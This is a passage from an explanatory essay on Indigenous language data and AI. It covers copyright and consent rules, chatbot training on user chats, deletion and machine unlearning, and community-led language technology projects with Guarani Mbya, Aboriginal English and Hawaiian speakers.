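A rule requiring permission in advance, or opt-in, would deal with the problem of silence. In 2026, a Canadian committee proposed one for training on copyrighted works. Geist objects that this would make Canada an outlier and keep Canadian content out of training. That exclusion would harm a small language more than English, because a model doesn't need any particular English novel, but it won't learn Inuktitut without training on it. Some communities would accept the exclusion and others wouldn't. An opt-in rule at least leaves the choice to someone in Canada, though the copyright owner would still make it.

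### Why copyright protects the wrong person

| Rule on training with copyrighted work | Where | If the copyright owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | Singapore; the United States, where training is fair use | Developers may train |
| Allowed unless the owner opts out | European Union | Developers may train |
| Permission needed first | Australia; proposed in Canada | Developers may not train |

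Creators and AI companies have fought over which of these rules to adopt. The British government backed an opt-out, backed away from it after a campaign by the creative industries, and has left the law unchanged. The choice matters less than it seems for Indigenous peoples, because under every rule only the copyright owner has a say.

Copyright suits works that a single author finishes at a particular moment. Morrow contrasts this with First Nations music in Australia, which communities keep alive by performing it, passing it on and changing it. Custodians share responsibility for a song, and cultural protocols determine who may use it and how. No one person wrote the song, so it is difficult to identify an author whom copyright law could protect. A recording does have a copyright owner, but often the wrong one. In many countries the copyright goes to whoever made or commissioned the recording,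 which for the 1965 tapes would be the linguist or the university.

Copyright also protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Morrow points out that AI developers can exploit this gap, since their models can extract the patterns underlying songs and books without reproducing them. Developers working with a language mostly want its patterns. No one holds copyright in how Māori speakers form a question or pronounce a vowel, and no one should, because learners would then need a licence.

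Copyright usually ends 50 or 70 years after the author's death, so anyone can legally copy a grammar by a missionary who died in 1900. A people's claim to the knowledge in that grammar does not expire, since the people still exists and may still follow the rules about who should know what. Morrow concludes that the lack of copyright makes using such material without permission more ethically fraught, because the cultural obligations continue after the legal ones end.

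Rights that never end make old work harder to reuse. Copyright expires partly so that later generations can build on such work without tracing anyone's heirs, and for some languages a dead missionary's grammar is among the best sources available. A community with permanent rights could still allow others to use these sources. The starter models that Pinhanez and colleagues propose would draw on such grammars and dictionaries with the community's approval.

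In Australia, the term for what copyright leaves out is Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, which includes language, stories, art and symbols. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) cites IP Australia, the government's intellectual property office, as saying that Australian law does not recognise it as a legal right, although existing rights protect parts of it.

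### The Australian inquiry

Australia is a useful test of how far copyright reform can go, because its government has taken the creators' side. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked for comments on a copyright exception for text and data mining. The government ruled the exception out in October, and the Commission's final report in December did not recommend it, according to the law firm Simpsons' *Productivity Commission recommends Australian Government wait and monitor*. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's control".

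A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August 2026, wrote to Albanese in October recommending a review of copyright settings. It said developers were training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) quotes the committee's co-chair, Jonno Duniam, as saying that copyright holders need control over their material as well as compensation.

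The committee tabled its final report on 24 November. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS welcomed the report's finding that creators must keep control of their work. The main copyright recommendation, Recommendation 31, is about payment, however. Karnika Bansal's *AI is learning from creators' work* (2026) explains that it calls for an "easier and fairer" way for creators and other copyright owners to collect money from companies that train large language models in Australia, and for heavy penalties for those that don't comply. The report doesn't specify how payment would work. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the report's more than 40 recommendations is law yet. Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.

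Payment and permission can conflict. According to Bansal, a payment scheme assumes that training can go ahead once the company has paid, whereas a copyright class action that Shine Lawyers began investigating on 20 November would argue that the training should not have happened without consent. Whether consent or only payment is required will depend on the details. The attorney-general said in September that the government preferred voluntary licensing, under which an owner can refuse. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an industry group, wrote to Albanese in November to protest that the government was also considering statutory licences and extended collective licensing.

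Under a statutory licence, anyone can use a work for a set fee and the owner can't refuse. For an Indigenous people that wants to keep ceremonial songs out of a model, this would be worse than the present rule. Under extended collective licensing, one organisation negotiates for everybody in a field, including people who never joined. But the field would be something like songwriters or publishers, so a Pitjantjatjara songwriter would be one member among thousands, and the Pitjantjatjara would still not be represented as a people.

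New Zealand offers no stronger legal basis, since it still had no Māori data sovereignty law when Kukutai wrote in 2024. The UN's Expert Mechanism sets out conditions for consent, but they do not bind companies.

### Who can say yes or no for a language

Even if a company accepts all of this and wants to ask permission first, it is not obvious whom it should ask. Duncan and colleagues put the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000, and 190,000 people can hold a conversation in the language. None of them owns it, and any of them may write in it, record themselves or teach it to a foreigner. If one of them wants her phone to understand Māori, others need a good reason to stop her. The question is harder still for Guarani, because most of its millions of speakers in Paraguay are not Indigenous. The makers of a dataset like FineWeb2 would need permission for more than a thousand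 languages, and if they treated silence as refusal, they would have to leave most of those languages out.

The hardest objection to asking for collective permission is that nobody owns a language. Part of this objection confuses a language with the things people have said in it. A family and an iwi can have a say over recordings of their grandmother without anyone owning Māori. In 2019 Air New Zealand angered Māori leaders by trying to trademark a logo containing "kia ora", a common greeting. People can object to that without claiming to own the greeting, since if nobody owns it, an airline shouldn't be able to register it.

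In her account of data governance, Craig describes information as a living treasure that people look after for others, not as something they own. A treasure can have several guardians, and a guardian can turn down a request without claiming to own it.

But some of the claims concern the language as a whole. Jones told Chandran, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." For Māori to make that decision, someone has to be able to speak on their behalf.

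The usual answer is a representative body, and Te Hiku has a better mandate than most. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes a 2013 meeting at Mahimaru Marae, a traditional meeting place, where elders resolved to nurture the Māori language of their region and to use new technology to make sure it survived. But that mandate covers only one region and its language, so Te Hiku probably could not agree to anything on behalf of speakers in the south, and its refusal would not bind another iwi. Craig works at an even more local level, the hapū, or sub-tribe. A company seeking permission could keep asking different bodies until one agreed.

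Legal recognition gives communities only limited control over their data. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Chandran that this power ends at the reservation's borders, and that collectors can escape a tribe's notice and jurisdiction. Tribes can't use it to stop a crawler that copies a video from a server in another state. He suggests data cooperatives, which could pay communities for their data and speed up research. A cooperative clearly represents the people who joined it, but it can't refuse on behalf of anyone else. Some communities have no suitable body to ask, and others have one that doesn't reply. The Nheengatu academy in Brazil, for example, did not answer a request.

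Layered consent reduces the need for one person or group to give permission for everything in a recording. If an elder told a story about a river in a 1992 radio interview, her family could decide about her voice, the station about the recording, and the iwi about the story. A developer would need all three to agree. This fits the way people share responsibility for such a recording.

1News' *What is real?* (2025) reported on an AI voice that speaks in the dialect of a particular iwi. A Māori liaison advisor found it "very hard" to tell from a human voice, and a student said it sounded like what you would hear at home. People also raised questions about who owns such a voice. The person who recorded it can consent to the use of their own voice, but many other people share the dialect.

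Asking for permission in layers causes delays. One untraceable grandchild could block a recording that everybody else wants in the dictionary, so communities would need a rule for missing people, such as letting the iwi decide after a public notice. The method also works only if someone kept a record of who spoke, who recorded them and on what terms, so nobody could apply it to Whisper's 1,381 hours.

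Uncertainty about who can refuse permission doesn't entitle a company to use the elder's interview, just as a dispute between heirs doesn't entitle a passer-by to move into the house. A company might argue more plausibly that it can use a public post that a speaker wrote for strangers to read, because the writer's wishes are fairly clear and the content isn't secret.

Everyday text and speech could be open on light conditions, while sacred or sensitive knowledge would need express permission from the people responsible for it. The conditions on Te Hiku's broadcast recordings follow this pattern by excluding restricted material. Someone still has to sort the material, which takes knowledge that isn't built into a crawler's filters. For example, a song may be harmless at a school concert but restricted at a funeral, even though the lyrics on the web page would be the same.

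Such rules also protect secrets better than they protect a people's say over its language. Weather reports, interviews and football commentary contain little that anyone would restrict, and a few hundred hours of ordinary speech can be enough to train a speech recogniser. A developer could respect every restriction on sacred material and still release a Māori-speaking assistant that no Māori body had approved.

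## Retraining on what users type, and getting data out again

A crawler copies only what somebody has put on the open web, but users also give chatbots text they never meant to publish, such as a family story that a granddaughter types in for help with the spelling. In the standard cycle, the company may train its next model on that text.

### From a conversation to training data

Suppose a student of Guarani Mbya asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph about her grandfather's village. She doesn't like the answer, so she types a better version of one sentence and clicks the thumbs-down button. Companies publish only outlines of what happens next, and the details vary, but the main steps are these:

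1. The company stores the conversation, and its software checks whether the student's settings allow training.
2. Software separates the conversation from her account and tries to remove personal details. In Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company describes cutting the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, and filtering or obscuring sensitive data.
3. People read some of the conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one.
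4. Developers turn this material into training examples. The model can practise predicting the student's own sentences, as it does with web pages, or learn to imitate the reviewer's improved answer. Ratings usually need an extra stage, in which developers train a second model to predict which answers people will like and then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher.
5. The company tests and releases the new version, and conversations with that version supply the next round. Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data continuously.

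The student's correction may give the next model information that no crawled page contains. The correction may also be wrong, and a reviewer who can't read Guarani Mbya wouldn't notice.

### Default settings in late 2026

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. By some estimates, the six companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers concluded that all six train on personal users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception, training only on the chats of people who had opted in, but it announced a change in August 2025. The conclusion about Amazon rests on a notice in its chatbot, because the company's written policies didn't mention AI training.

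The defaults have changed little since. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations unless the user objects. The settings and retention periods for four of them come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's notice, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Microsoft's privacy page for Copilot:

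| Assistant | Setting to turn off | Chats it keeps out of training | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone" | New ones | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Gemini | "Keep activity" | Future ones | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat; 72 hours if the setting is off |
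| Claude | Model improvement | New and old ones, in future training | Up to 5 years for training, without the user's identity; 30 days if the user declines training |
| Copilot | "Training on conversation activity", with a separate setting for voice | Future ones | 18 months |

Anthropic describes training on chats as something the user chooses to allow, while King and colleagues classify it as opt-out. Both descriptions fit a setting that the company shows to users but that stays on unless they turn it off.

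King and colleagues found no clear way for Meta's American users to opt out. In the European Union, Meta promised in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that people could use a form to object at any time. Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless somebody in the conversation shares them with its AI, so one cousin in a family group chat can pass on what an aunt wrote.

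The opt-outs also have exceptions. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of a person's chats along with their feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company can train models for its safety team on conversations that its safety systems have flagged, even if the user has opted out. All three companies' temporary or incognito modes offer more protection, but the user has to switch them on.

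Chats can also become public when users share them. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared, until a public backlash made it stop. They found that Amazon did the same, with the user's name removed. Once a conversation is on a public page, any other company's crawler can copy it, regardless of the user's training setting.

### Fifty people and one story

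Now suppose that 50 people know a story that only certain members of their community may tell. Over several years, each of them independently has a 2% chance of typing it into a chatbot that trains on chats. Each person therefore has a 98% chance of keeping it out, and the chance that all 50 do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

chance that the story enters the data = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The story has a 64% chance of reaching the company even though each person is very unlikely to type it in. If 40 of the 50 turn training off, the chance from the other ten is still about 18%. To bring the group's risk below 5%, each of the 50 would need to have only about a one in a thousand chance of typing it in.

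These numbers are invented, and people don't act independently. If a teacher asks a whole class to write down local stories with a chatbot's help, several copies of the same story may arrive at once. If the average stays at 2% per person, this clustering makes it less likely that the story leaks at all. But it makes any leak worse, because a model is more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data.

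Individual consent doesn't settle a collective claim. In the example, the story enters the data even if 49 people refuse and only one leaves a setting on. If the community had a collective right to consent, its elders or its assembly could refuse once on behalf of all 50.

Companies' terms generally treat the user as having the right to decide how the material they enter is used. xAI, for example, tells users of its chatbot Grok that they own what they put in and that they grant the company certain rights to use it. That is sensible for a shopping list or the user's own poem, but typing out a clan's story doesn't make the user its owner. Google asks people to upload only content that they have permission to use. This recognises that other people may have rights in the material, but it leaves the user to work out what those rights are. The rule is also easy to miss, because a granddaughter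 who wants help with her spelling probably doesn't think of that as uploading content.

Privacy filters protect people from some harms, but they don't close this gap. King and colleagues report that Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details before training, and tries to blur faces in images. A restricted story may contain none of these. California's privacy law, which King and colleagues used as their main standard, treats facts about a consumer's health, religious beliefs or ethnic origin as sensitive. A story about how a river came to be isn't a fact about any consumer, so a filter that works perfectly could still leave the whole story in the training data.

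Some harm can also occur before training. If only initiated members of the community may hear the story, that restriction is already broken when a contractor reads it while checking the chatbot's answers. King and colleagues cite journalists' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and routinely saw details that identified users. Removing the account name protects the granddaughter's identity, but the reviewer can still read the story.

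People have always been able to tell secrets to outsiders, and no community could stop them. The calculation would give the same result if each of the 50 had a 2% chance of telling a visiting anthropologist. But a person who talks to an anthropologist knows that somebody is listening, and may think of a chatbot as a spelling aid. A community that supervised everyone's phone to prevent such disclosures would intrude on its members far more than the company does. People need to be able to ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce without going through a committee.

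A company has no obvious alternative. It could offer to block particular stories, but the community would first have to hand them over. It could exclude every chat in a given language from training, but software often fails to recognise small languages, and the granddaughter may tell the story in English or Portuguese. Excluding those chats would also stop the chatbot from learning from speakers who want it to improve in their language.

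The companies' business accounts come closest to a collective control. OpenAI doesn't train on chats in its business and education workspaces by default, and each organisation decides for its whole workspace whether to share data. A tribal school or language centre that bought such accounts could refuse on behalf of everyone who used them. King and colleagues criticise this as a two-tier system, because organisations that pay get privacy by default while ordinary users have to find a setting. The school's refusal also wouldn't cover students' personal accounts, which they would probably use at home.

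### Learners outvoting fluent speakers

Companies argue that speakers get a better product in return. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives colloquial phrases and local references as examples of what its models can learn from conversations. Meta makes a similar case for training on European users' data, saying it wants its models to understand those users' dialects, humour and very local knowledge.

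This argument is stronger for a small language than for English. When most of the crawled text in a language is scripture, a few thousand ordinary conversations about homework and bus times could supply vocabulary that a developer would struggle to find elsewhere. But this only works if people talk to the chatbot in that language, and it also matters who those people are. The Guarani Mbya students seldom used their language online, even with each other.

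When people are reviving a language, many of the users will be learners. Suppose 100 people compare two ways of phrasing a sentence, one from a school textbook and one that elders use. Ninety are learners, and 70% of them choose the textbook phrasing because they recognise it. The other ten are fluent, and all of them choose the elders' phrasing. The textbook phrasing wins by 63 votes to 37, so training pushes the model towards it. This could easily happen with Māori, because learners and casual speakers outnumber highly proficient ones.

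Learners may also click thumbs up on sentences that are wrong, because they don't notice the errors. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, cite research in which ChatGPT wrote in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Some of the text sounded natural but contained errors of meaning that native speakers could spot.

Chatbots have a related problem with dialects. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues summarise, researchers wrote to ChatGPT in eight non-standard varieties of English and counted how many of each variety's features the replies kept. The replies had at least 84% fewer of these features for every variety, and over 96% fewer for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers rated the chatbot's comprehension 10% worse than for standard English, and its replies 12% more condescending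 and 22% more demeaning.

The experiment covered only English, and it doesn't show that user feedback caused the preference for standard forms. The web text the model was first trained on is a more likely cause. But retraining on chats could strengthen the preference. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who get poor answers in their own dialect have a reason to switch to the standard one. If they do, the next batch of conversations will contain less of the dialect, and the next model will have fewer examples of it to learn from.

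Indigenous languages have their own standard varieties and rankings among varieties. Smith and colleagues mention research in Ecuador that found people see speakers of standard Quechua as better educated but less Indigenous than speakers of local varieties. If students and officials who write standard Quechua use a chatbot most, a village variety could lose ground to both Spanish and standard Quechua.

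Making the model imitate every user's dialect wouldn't necessarily help. In another study that Smith and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used their own variety. People may be insulted or delighted when a company's software uses their family's dialect. The company can't tell which from the number of thumbs up, because that total combines ratings from people who speak the dialect with ratings from people who don't.

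Developers could give fluent speakers' ratings more weight, but they would have to know who is fluent, and removing users' identities makes this harder. Google keeps some related data with reviewed chats, including the language and location, but this would not distinguish a beginner from an elder in the same town. Opt-outs add to the difficulty because the people with most reason to refuse are often those whose corrections would most improve the model. If all ten fluent speakers in the example turned training off to protect what they know, the textbook phrasing would win with 70% of the vote instead of 63%.

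### Iceland's volunteers

A language community can deal with this by organising its own corrections. Smith and colleagues discuss how Iceland did so with OpenAI. Most Icelanders speak English or another second language, and some feared that Icelandic could not remain the country's default language as life moved online. The government partnered with OpenAI to improve GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, assembled 40 volunteers to train the model on Icelandic grammar and cultural knowledge.

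The organisers chose who gave the feedback, which avoided the problem of learners outvoting fluent speakers. The volunteers also knew what they were contributing to, unlike someone who had merely left a setting on. Icelanders wanted a widely used chatbot that handled their language better, and they got one without paying to train a model of that size.

OpenAI got a better product in Icelandic, a language for which it had little data. Smith and colleagues write that it is unclear how much Icelandic speakers share in the financial benefits over time. They see a trade-off in which a community quickly gains a useful tool but gives up long-term control of its data and a fair share of the value. They consider this trade-off avoidable and recommend giving Icelandic speakers a central role in developing and managing the tools that use their work.

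Control may matter more than money in the long run. A company probably earns a modest income from a few hundred thousand speakers, and the volunteers may have been happy to work for the sake of the language. But if a later model is worse at Icelandic, the volunteers can't go back to the earlier one or repair the new one themselves, because OpenAI holds the weights.

Iceland also had advantages that few Indigenous peoples share. It has a national government that can negotiate on behalf of the language, and a local company with the skills to organise the work. A people of 6,000 without either would negotiate from a much weaker position and find it harder to notice if the results were bad.

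### Deleting a chat, and what stays in the model

Suppose the granddaughter realises what she has done and deletes the conversation. It disappears from her screen at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, except those they must keep for reasons such as security or the law.

That may be too late for copies that the company has already prepared for training. OpenAI makes an exception for chats that it has de-identified and separated from the account. When a user deletes her activity, Google doesn't delete chats that its reviewers have seen, because they are no longer connected to her account. It keeps them for up to three years. Separating chats from accounts protects her privacy but also makes withdrawal harder, since nobody can look up which conversation was hers. Elders who wanted to remove the story on the community's behalf would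 find this even harder, because they wouldn't know which of the 50 people had typed it.

Even if the company finds and deletes every copy of the story, models it has already trained on the story do not change. Anthropic says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but that the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models.

The reason lies in the rule by which training software adjusts the weights after each small batch of text:

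new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the model's errors on that batch would grow fastest. Subtracting a little of it from the weights reduces those errors. A batch that contains the story changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The next batch starts from those changed weights, so its gradient and every later one are slightly different too. Engineers can't simply subtract the story's contribution at the end, as they might take one person's height out of an average, because everything the model learned later built on it.

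A single conversation among trillions of words usually has too little effect on a model to matter, and the model probably couldn't retell the story. But models sometimes memorise passages, especially ones that recur in the training data. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training "even if prompted". A loose retelling of a restricted story could also be as serious as an exact copy, because custodians object to outsiders knowing what happens in it.

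### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The only sure method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. The proposal to re-release Whisper without Māori would have required this. Retraining a very large model is so expensive that no company would do it for one family's story.

Developers can reduce the work of removing data if they plan ahead. They can divide the training data into, for example, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. To remove a document, they then retrain only the model trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the work. However, each model is trained on much less text, so the combination tends to perform worse than a single model trained on everything. This drawback is especially serious for a language that has very little text.

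Most research therefore concerns approximate methods, which adjust the finished model. Developers typically train it a little more to make the unwanted text less likely, while checking that its other answers stay about the same. This can stop a model from producing a passage in response to ordinary questions, but it is much less reliable at removing the underlying knowledge. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten facts by rephrasing the question or by briefly fine-tuning the model on related material, which suggests that these methods often hide information that is still in the weights.

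A community would have trouble checking whether a story had been removed from a model. If the model no longer produces the story when an elder asks for it, it may have lost the story or only learned to refuse, and the elder can't tell which from its answers. The elder would also have to type the story, or at least describe it, to run the test. The developers would need the story too, since they can't make the model less likely to produce a passage without knowing what the passage is.

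King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both the personal information they had trained on and the algorithms they had built with it. A legal order can therefore require a company to delete a model as well as a dataset. But when King and colleagues wrote in 2025, the Commission had not taken such action over privacy against a large developer of language models. Its orders also concerned personal information, so they offer little help to a people whose claim is to a shared story.

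All of this assumes that the company controls every copy of the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can take the file down and release a cleaned version, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded or the models they have built from them. Even if OpenAI retrained Whisper without Māori, the 2022 version would still be in use. Safeguards against repeating private text are also weaker in models with published weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards with further training.

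User conversations could end up in such a file. Meta's description of its training data covers both its own chatbot and the models it offers to outside developers through an open platform, and the sources include people's interactions with its AI features.

A people is supposed to be able to withdraw its free, prior and informed consent at any point. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can respond to a withdrawal by keeping the data out of the next version and retiring the old one. Once the weights are published, the company can't retire the old version, because other people may have copies. A developer who asks a community for data should therefore explain, before anyone agrees, that publishing the weights is permanent.

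The same mathematics applies to a model that a community trains itself. But fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand sentences takes far less computing than building a large one, so the community can go back to the base model and fine-tune it again without the story. This works only if the community has recorded who contributed what and kept control of every copy of the model.

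## How a community decides which tools to build, or to stop

In the community-led cycle, people try a rough tool early, so they can ask for something different, or decide they want no tool, before they hand over any data. Pinhanez and colleagues drew up this cycle after a project with the Guarani Mbya, which ended when the community asked them to stop.

### Fourteen workshops at a Guarani Mbya school

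The team began contacting Indigenous groups and organisations in Brazil in 2022. After several meetings, the Tenondé Porã community, on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited the researchers in 2023 to try out writing assistants with its high school students. About 1,500 people live on the community's land, and their main language is Guarani Mbya.

The researchers had read a good deal about designing technology with Indigenous communities and found many principles but very little about how to run a workshop. They modelled the workshops on their meetings with the community's leaders, where anyone could speak and talk continued at its own pace until people agreed. Students could come and go or stop to smoke their pipes, and small children were welcome to watch. The team ran 14 two-hour workshops this way over three months.

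In the second workshop, the researchers showed the students a translator from Guarani Mbya into Portuguese that they knew was bad. They wanted the students to see them fail at something the students could do easily, so that nobody would treat the researchers as the experts. The translator also served as a "technology probe", a rough piece of technology that designers show people to learn how they react.

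The students had almost no use for the translator, but it got them talking about what would help them write, and the team turned to word completion, next-word suggestions and a dictionary. The evidence that students preferred these tools comes from conversations, not a vote or a count of clicks. The preference is plausible, though, because the students spoke Guarani Mbya fluently but were still learning to write it, and a translation into Portuguese doesn't help with that.

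In the next prototype, a student who typed "Avax" got a list of words starting with those letters, with their meanings in Portuguese. Typing a space brought up guesses at the next word. The researchers saw students accept few of these suggestions and make little use of the translator. Many students struggled with the laptops because they were used to typing on phones. By the third workshop, however, the students were writing longer and more complex sentences.

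The software may not have caused that. There was no comparison group, and the students also got regular practice and a lot of attention. One of the best workshops used pictures of a recent Guarani protest over land rights and the clash with riot police that followed. Many students knew people who had been there, so they probably had more they wanted to write about.

Pinhanez and colleagues describe the outcomes as limited. They produced no high-quality technology and put no tool into regular use. They think the main result was that they, the students and the community came to understand what bringing AI to an Indigenous language would involve. Some students took the visitors' interest as a sign that their own culture had value. Others wanted to learn programming, and on the first day one asked when the computer science lessons would start.

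### Why the project could stop

High-speed internet had reached the community only a year before the project, and people were still debating which websites and apps to allow. After four months, the Tenondé Porã told the researchers they were worried about exposing their language and culture to the internet. The community asked the researchers to suspend their activities while it deliberated. The researchers assured the community that the project had collected no language data, thanked them, and stopped work on the Guarani Mbya writing assistant.

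Several things made it easy to stop. The team was there by invitation, so it knew whom it had to answer to, and the community already had a way of making decisions together. There were no student texts to return or delete. The researchers also had rules against sharing their data or models with the public or other AI researchers, and against testing a prototype without the community's express authorisation, so outsiders were unlikely to have copies.

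The tools also worked poorly, which made suspending them easier. If half the school had been doing its homework with the assistant, the students would have lost much more from a suspension, and some of them might have argued against it. Finally, the researchers were testing a prototype that no business depended on, and they chose to respect the request.

The suspension applied to the writing assistant, not to every use of the language. The dictionaries and folk tales used to build the translator were still in print, and *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes later experiments on Guarani Mbya translation. The Tenondé Porã are only one of the communities that speak the language, so they could hardly have decided for all of them whether other uses should stop.

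In the standard cycle, a community with the same worries would have far fewer chances to step in:

| Step | What a community can stop in the standard cycle | What it can stop in the community-led cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the first data | Crawling of websites it runs | The building of a starter model |
| Training | Nothing | Training on its private data |
| Release | Nothing, except through public pressure | Any test or release |
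| Use | Use in its own schools or on its own network | The same, and the project itself |
| Collecting users' data | Collection from accounts it manages | All collection |
| Retraining | Future training on chats from those accounts | All retraining on its data |

Of these points in the standard cycle, use is probably where a community has the most control. A community that runs its own school can keep a chatbot out of lessons, and the Tenondé Porã were already discussing limits on apps. But this only stops its members from using the chatbot there. The company can keep crawling pages in the language and offering the model to everyone else, and the community's students lose a tool that might have helped them with chemistry.

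The right-hand column assumes that developers keep their promises and never publish the weights.

### What experienced researchers recommend

The Guarani Mbya team arrived with a type of tool in mind and then asked what would be useful. *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) reports interviews, held between October 2022 and June 2023, with 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. Every interviewee said that a project must start with a community's need, and that outsiders learn to recognise such needs through long relationships. Many added that it should not start with a technology. They did encourage technologists to demonstrate existing tools and let communities experiment with them, which is close to what happened at the Guarani Mbya school.

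Most interviewees said that the communities they worked with mainly wanted to pass on their culture through language, so several suggested tools for searching and labelling old recordings in archives. Others wanted better support for signed Aboriginal languages, or for languages such as Australian Kriol, which many people use at work, at school and in clinics. Interviewees disagreed somewhat about scale. Several wanted to design for one community and then let others adapt the template, while others cared more about the skills people gain from building a tool.

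Based on these interviews, Cooper and colleagues recommend a repeating process. Researchers first ask a community about its goals for its language, and work through its representative bodies, which people already trust. The two sides then negotiate who controls the money, the data and the results. If the project needs recordings, collecting them should benefit the participants, for example by teaching them how the technology works. They should store the results in a format the community can still open later, since, as one interviewee put it, "Apps and websites are disposable." Researchers should begin with one or two communities before adapting the work for others.

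Cooper and colleagues give much more advice on how to start a project than on how a community might stop one. A community that wanted the right to stop a project would have to negotiate for it during the talks about control.

Most of the 17 interviewees were not Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. The research team already knew the first ones it interviewed. Their advice is therefore good evidence of what experienced researchers have learned, but much weaker evidence of what communities want. Community members can do this research themselves. *Re-educating Educated Ones* (2026), a study of language revitalisation in the Chittagong Hill Tracts of Bangladesh, had three researchers from the Chakma community whose needs it investigated.

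### Speech recognition for Aboriginal English

Google has relied on those interviews to choose a tool. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's partnership with the University of Western Australia. About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, which speech recognisers support poorly. It grew out of forced contact with English-speaking settlers and has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary.

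Google funded the project and set its goal, which was better speech recognition. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from having full control over the aims. To show that speakers of Aboriginal English would benefit, they cite interviews by Cooper and colleagues, though most of the interviewees were not Indigenous. They also say there is little research on what these speakers need. Some might prefer to switch to standard English when they talk to a machine.

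Indigenous participants had much more influence over how the project worked. The team invited Aboriginal scholars onto an advisory committee before it had secured funding. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher on the team, had previously worked with the linguist Celeste Rodríguez Louro on recordings of "yarning", an Indigenous form of group storytelling and conversation. People had spoken freely, including about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and the two researchers did not want a technology company to have such material. For the Google project, an Indigenous-owned company designed prompts on general topics instead, and people could record themselves at home. Collard and other Indigenous researchers were to check the recordings and erase anything culturally unsafe before sharing them.

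The team also had to decide what counts as a mistake. Some Aboriginal people deliberately write "Blak" instead of "Black", but a standard word error rate treats the two spellings as different words. The researchers plan to add a list of accepted spellings to the calculation and to ask community members how much exact transcription matters to them. They report no accuracy results, so it is unclear whether this approach leads to a better recogniser.

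The November 2023 research agreement includes a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property that commits Google and the university to negotiate how far Australian protocols should apply. The clause gives nobody outside the partnership the power to stop the project.

### Teachers in Hawaiʻi

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, left more of the design open, although they too had chosen the general type of tool. They wanted tools for auditing, which here means checking a chatbot's answers for errors and bias. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which offers teaching in Hawaiian. Hawaiʻi's public schools must include Hawaiian language and culture in their lessons. All but one of the educators had used AI, and about 40% had used it for tasks related to Hawaiian culture, such as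 translating material into Hawaiian.

The researchers showed each group real AI output, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a chat with a simulated Captain Cook who described his voyages as feats of navigation, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom. Two groups then sketched as many ideas for tools as they could in about ten minutes, and the other two developed some of those ideas into storyboards.

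The participants had five main complaints about how AI handled Hawaiian culture. It got facts wrong, described the culture only superficially, presented history from a Western point of view, missed the diversity of the islands' people, and treated Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. One teacher had used ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and noticed that it mixed up two stories about Maui. Each workshop opened with a presentation on AI and its biases, which may have influenced what people brought up, but half the participants said they had already come across biased output themselves.

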